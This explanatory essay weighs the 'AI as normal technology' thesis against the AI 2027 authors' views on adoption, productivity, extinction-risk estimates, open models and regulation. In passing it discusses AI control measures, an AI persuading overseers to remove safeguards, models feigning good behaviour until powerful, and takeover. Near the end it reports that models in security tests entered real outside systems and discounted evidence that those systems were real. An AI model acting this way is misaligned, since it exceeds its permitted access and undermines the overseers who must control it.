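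The revised starting point for hours is above the top of the essay's range. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* also gives a higher range for late 2024, 1% to 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor reported the best figures available to them, but the same economists now think use was heavier than those figures suggested.

Since then, the share of work hours that AI assists has grown by about half. Whether that is slow depends on how the growth continues. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, AI would assist half of all work hours in about 35 years. If it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach half in eight or nine years. The slower path would fit the normal technology thesis much better, but seven quarters of data are too few to show which path adoption is following.

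The August 2026 figures are inconclusive. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* lists 60.8% of adults and 40.5% of workers as using generative AI, with 5.3% of work hours spent using it and 2.1% of hours saved, all below the spring figures. But it also gives about 44% for use at work, so the 40.5% may count only people who had used AI in the past week. If so, weekly use had risen slightly, from 39.2%. Even if use did fall, one lower quarter means little, because use at work also dipped from 33% to 31% in late 2024 before climbing again.

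The 2024 paper on the same survey reported that generative AI had reached 39.5% of adults two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers (PCs) 20% three years after the IBM PC went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a PC cost far more than a chatbot and that the comparison did not account for hours of use. They thought it "quite possible" that generative AI was really spreading much more slowly than PCs had.

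The later figures weaken that suggestion. The 2024 paper found similar workplace adoption rates for generative AI and PCs, but Harvard University now reports that generative AI reached its current level at work in a third of the time PCs took. This comparison is still based on the number of people using each technology rather than hours of use, so the objection about intensity still applies.

### Firms and heavy users

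Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely depending on the firms sampled. The US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, and Gowder notes that over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. The rate was still rising by July and was generally higher among larger firms, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share paying for AI above half in September, but it uses data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may be more willing than most firms to buy software.

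How much people use AI is more informative than any of these headline rates. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. That figure includes use at home, so it doesn't contradict the slower growth in hours of AI use at work.

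A small group of heavy users also raises the averages. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). Among the workers, 55% did not use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week. That 9% accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

### The reply from the AI 2027 authors

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor and argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most careful. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s needed meetings, a large contract, specialists to install it and training for its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a language model only has to type in the treatment plan. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its authors, a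 doctor, says the figure matches what he sees among colleagues. It argues that AI spreads unusually fast because it is so general that people can consult it as they would an assistant, often without asking their employer.

They also reject hours of use as a measure of importance, because brief use can still matter. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. A government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. Some journalists suspected this had happened with the US tariffs of April 2025, though the government denied it.

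Their most important point is that AI laboratories, governments and the military matter far more than other adopters. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the obstacles that slow a hospital hardly apply to them. If AI speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence, the laboratories could use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. The authors note that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, while their own scenario had not expected this until late 2026. They concede that factories and robots would be slower.

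No finding about ordinary workplaces would refute the argument about laboratories, since it rests on recursive self-improvement. The claim that individuals bypass institutions is easier to test, and the 2024 survey contains some evidence against it. Of workers whose employers encouraged them to use generative AI, 82.9% did, compared with 7.1% of other workers. Since 27% of workers reported such encouragement, about four in five of those using AI at work had been encouraged to do so. Some employers may have been encouraging what their staff already did, but workers did not usually use AI quietly against their firm's wishes.

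AI use in some medical work is well below what was predicted. The St. Louis Fed article draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 workers conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. Only 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses used AI for their jobs. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8% did, though a measure based on the content of their work had predicted 61%. Prescribing treatments also involved far less AI than predicted. The economists pointed to privacy rules and the harm errors can cause, both limits that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

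The 76% figure for doctors could still be accurate. It counts doctors who use ChatGPT in making decisions, even rarely, while the survey's task figures count people whom AI regularly helps with a particular task. A doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot to look for mistakes would be in the first count but perhaps not the second. In law, the same survey's results favour AI 2027, since workers used AI to research laws and precedents much more than predicted. A plausible reason is that a lawyer can check a citation before filing it. The prediction about high-stakes work remains open, but these findings suggest that AI will spread unevenly there, starting with tasks that a professional can check.

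### From use to output

Even widespread use of AI matters little to the economy unless people produce more with it. St. Louis Fed economists pointed out that workers who finish early without telling their employers may spend the saved time on leisure, which makes them better off but leaves output unchanged. Time saved on one task can also be lost to a delay at the next.

Soto and colleagues give this as one reason why experiments consistently find gains from AI tools while the wider economy shows little. The experiments typically measure a single task, such as how fast a programmer writes code. If the bottleneck is another task, the firm's output grows by less, just as partly automated research can go no faster than the remaining human work allows. Results from information work also may not carry over to industries such as construction.

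Economists disagree about whether US productivity figures show any effect from AI yet. In March, Imas saw signs of gains from AI in revised data (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026) concluded that the effects so far appear small and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

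National figures can't settle this because the effect implied by the work-hours calculation is too small to pick out from ordinary variation. The share of work hours assisted by AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in nearly two years, which at a 25% gain adds about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. Firms also report small effects. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In another survey, executives at US firms did report gains, but Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

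The evidence on employment is mixed too. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects so far as small, with some signs of them among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects younger workers through slower hiring, not layoffs. Overall unemployment can stay moderate while that happens. The damage may also come later, because people who don't get a first job miss what they would have learned in it.

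If later research found that AI had cut hiring across many occupations, that would be serious evidence against slow diffusion, because it would mean firms had reorganised around AI within a few years of ChatGPT's launch.

The finding that AI use is wide but shallow can be read as support for either side. The 6.3% of work hours fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and the 9% of workers who account for most of the time saved fits "AI 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of a transformation lasting decades is still open, but it would count against them if AI added a full percentage point to productivity growth every year. At a 25% gain per assisted hour, that would require the share of hours assisted to rise by four percentage points a year, about three times the recent pace. More capable systems could have the same effect with fewer hours by raising the gain on each. In either case, Soto and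 colleagues would expect productivity to grow faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in the rest, but as of July 2026 the trends had remained fairly consistent across industries.

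## Whether the risks justify restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting AI development begins by distinguishing intelligence from power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They consider intelligence less important than power, and too poorly defined for ranking species or machines on one scale. People today have nearly the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

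To escape human control, an AI system would have to turn its capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they want to keep systems from gaining power. Narayanan told the podcast Hard Fork that power depends partly on the environment in which people deploy a system, which "is something that we control" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). People who fear superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power. They concentrate on alignment, which means training a system to act as its developers and users intend.

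Most of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve them without checking. They expect markets to reward good control, and cite self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. They admit that this didn't happen with social media, since it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although AI 2027 counts the military among the adopters that matter most.

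The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied that a concept can be useful even when some cases are unclear. Its writers borrowed a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which applied the opposing argument to size and concluded that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is bigger by any sensible measure. The group expects AI to surpass human intelligence just as clearly.

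They support control too, but only as a way to buy time while AI is close to human level. They compare the stage after that to espionage. A spam filter works because its owner knows that the filter isn't on the spammer's side, and that no spammer will spend a country's resources on one inbox. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so it also has to check that its own staff are loyal.

The joke about size answers the complaint about the word "superintelligence", but Narayanan and Kapoor's plan depends instead on AI never becoming much more capable than people who work with AI. If their prediction about persuasion is wrong, for example, a system might persuade its overseers to remove a safeguard it couldn't break. The two sides have since moved closer, agreeing in a joint essay in Asterisk that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The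 AI 2027 team still expects controls other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

### Extinction probabilities

Some advocates of restriction rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody could justify these estimates well enough for a government to act on them.

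A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also use a precise model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. No comparable model of AI exists, so forecasters have only their personal judgement.

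Those judgements vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The participants gave these chances of extinction by AI before 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

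A good record on other questions would not show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by only

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Chance variation in scores is so much larger than the difference between the two forecasters that Narayanan and Kapoor estimate it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell them apart. The number is that high because the test mixes rare events with common ones. A few thousand forecasts would be enough if the test used only events that the second forecaster rated at 1%, since about 10 in 2,000 would happen instead of the predicted 20. But even that test needs thousands of comparable rare events, and there are none comparable to extinction.

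In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added the category of speculative risk, meaning a risk whose true probability might be zero and which research could settle. Early that year astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different, because more observation can't reveal how the future will unfold, but they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, like the asteroid. They argue that an AI that took orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They acknowledge that a system might instead behave well until it had enough power, and that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem.

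The AI Futures Project called the distinction incoherent. Estimates of nuclear war also rest on judgement, and the middle half of forecasts on Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Its writers also recalled that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the threat of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. The writers accused Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety. The asteroid example supports the critics, because astronomers responded to that speculative risk by tracking it closely.

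The strength of the reply is clearest in a cost-benefit calculation. A restriction is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the restriction, r is the fraction of that risk it removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. A government that rejects a restriction on these grounds has assumed that p × r is small, even if it never names a number. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that r may be negative, because restrictions are likely to make extinction more probable. A reader of the July 2024 essay pointed out that this claim has no firmer basis than the estimates they reject. Another reader identified a problem for both sides. Making AI controllable is part of making a good product, so nobody can say what p would be if people did nothing about the risk.

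Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Better forecasts would not refute this principle, because it is about how a state must justify restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not treat a risk estimate of 3% as a measurement. But their opposition to restricting AI does not follow from this. A rough estimate can still justify precautions with few downsides, and they support many of those themselves.

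### Safety outside the model

Many proposals for safer AI aim to make the model refuse dangerous requests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such refusals cannot stop most misuse, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only remind an employee about a deadline, and the criminal never shows the model the harmful web page it links to. A model couldn't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones, so the better defences are scanners that check messages and lists that block known malicious sites. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add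 the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also thought companies could usefully monitor accounts, because a user's purpose is easier to judge from hundreds of requests than from one. They wanted outsiders to lead tests of what attackers could do with a model, because a developer that found a serious danger it could not fix would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

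A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded this in the exceptions in their original essay. Their phishing argument is strong where harmful and harmless requests look identical, but weaker where a request is suspicious in itself or where a model carries out the whole attack and so has much more of the context.

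### What open models add

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it after release, so some governments and researchers have considered restricting such models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging them by marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Narayanan was one of the 25 authors. They set out six steps and applied them to two kinds of misuse:

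| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
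| 3. Assess existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Open models make it easier for non-experts and have harmed real people |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against it | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Models run on a laptop, so recalling them is not feasible |
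| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance with attackers stays roughly stable | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Four, including those on bioweapons and cybersecurity, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The bioweapons study showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not how much of it people could already find on the internet. These gaps meant the studies could not by themselves show that open models had made society less safe, though they did not prove the studies wrong.

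The framework has limits, some of which its authors listed. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and leaves out AI takeover. Its ratings also depend on what models can do at the time, so a low rating for cybersecurity in February 2024 is weak evidence about models that are far better at finding flaws.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who may build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They think such policies would fail, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licences. They also think the attempt would be dangerous. If a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows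 let worms spread in the 2000s. And a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences if someone stole a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. Much of what they recommend would be useful however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. They would also promote competition and open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote both cautiously and be ready to change course.

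That admission limits what the two sides can agree on, but they agree on a good deal. In Asterisk they jointly supported:

- requiring leading developers to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits during and after training;
- protecting whistleblowers and outside safety researchers;
- keeping today's AI from autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and data centres;
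- building governments' capacity to track AI;
- watching for rapid, secret gains in capability, such as recursive self-improvement might bring.

They did not endorse licensing or limits on open models. Most of the measures on the shared list produce information that would help governments decide later whether stronger measures were necessary.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked whether there was any level of capability that humanity should not reach without years of preparation. Narayanan said he would be convinced that stronger measures were justified if cyberattackers gained on defenders as AI improved. He saw no such evidence at the time and wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the US defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016.

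Cotra then described a hypothetical randomised trial in which AI enabled high school students to make smallpox. Narayanan said he would rather tighten controls on the materials, but could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence were compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. A pause could do so only if open models were well behind the best closed ones.

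This precondition is in tension with his support for open models. If open models keep up with the frontier, a pause that waits for a trial to show the danger will come too late to do much good. Cotra raised this problem, imagining people in 2027 who wished they had restricted open models in 2025. Narayanan saw some value in keeping the option to restrict them, but thought the loss of freedom too great without much more evidence. He was relying on danger rising gradually enough for good measurement to reveal it in time, while Cotra expected less warning.

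The cyber condition was challenged in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a model that found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old, and turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations. These included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and the aim was to help them prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

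Narayanan and Kapoor expected defenders to use powerful AI to find and repair old flaws. But the defenders got the model first because one company chose to limit who had it, which is a form of nonproliferation. With an open-weight release, attackers would have had it on the same day. The head start was also short. On 9 June, according to Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

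Counts of flaws or attacks don't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because they leave out how quickly defenders repair their systems. It is therefore still unclear whether better tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. The low 2024 risk rating was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, which now needs to be reassessed for each open model that approaches this level.

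In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The error supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on the environment, though it also shows that people may not control that environment as well as they think. Anthropic also judged the models misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Better control of the environment or better alignment might have prevented the incidents. They provide little evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, and none about bioweapons.

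Some AI companies now propose limits themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor support outside testing. But the power to block training is much closer to the licensing they oppose, and neither of Narayanan's conditions has clearly been met.

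### Critics of the word "normal"

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published the same month, is their latest statement of the position. In it, the three announced a nonprofit research organisation called STABL and distinguished their view from those of two camps. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They noted that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to limit AI's adoption. The three expect institutions to slow AI's effects, but want them reformed so that the benefits arrive sooner. If slow clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster.

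Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central", with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so nonproliferation looks impractical to them. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, to get early warning of recursive self-improvement. This is a more watchful position than in April 2025, when they saw no need to plan for a rapid takeoff.

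Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, attacks Narayanan and Kapoor from the opposite side to *AI 2027*. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, agrees that people who predict extinction exaggerate what AI can do, but she thinks that calling AI normal makes it seem like the next step in inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers present their work as neutral although it serves the corporations and government agencies that pay for it. Watters asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suggests that people may have got used to the industry's false claims.

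Part of this criticism doesn't apply to what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They used "snake oil" mainly for predictive AI rather than generative AI, which has improved a great deal since. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they wrote in a heading of their 2025 guide that normal doesn't mean mundane. They warn that AI may bring exploitation and inequality, as the Industrial Revolution did.

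Her objection is stronger against the November 2026 position. There, Narayanan and his colleagues criticise people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself, and their own programme is mostly about how society should adapt to AI. A school that decides against AI in its classrooms may be making a considered choice about education, and researchers studying bottlenecks can easily treat that choice as an obstacle to remove.
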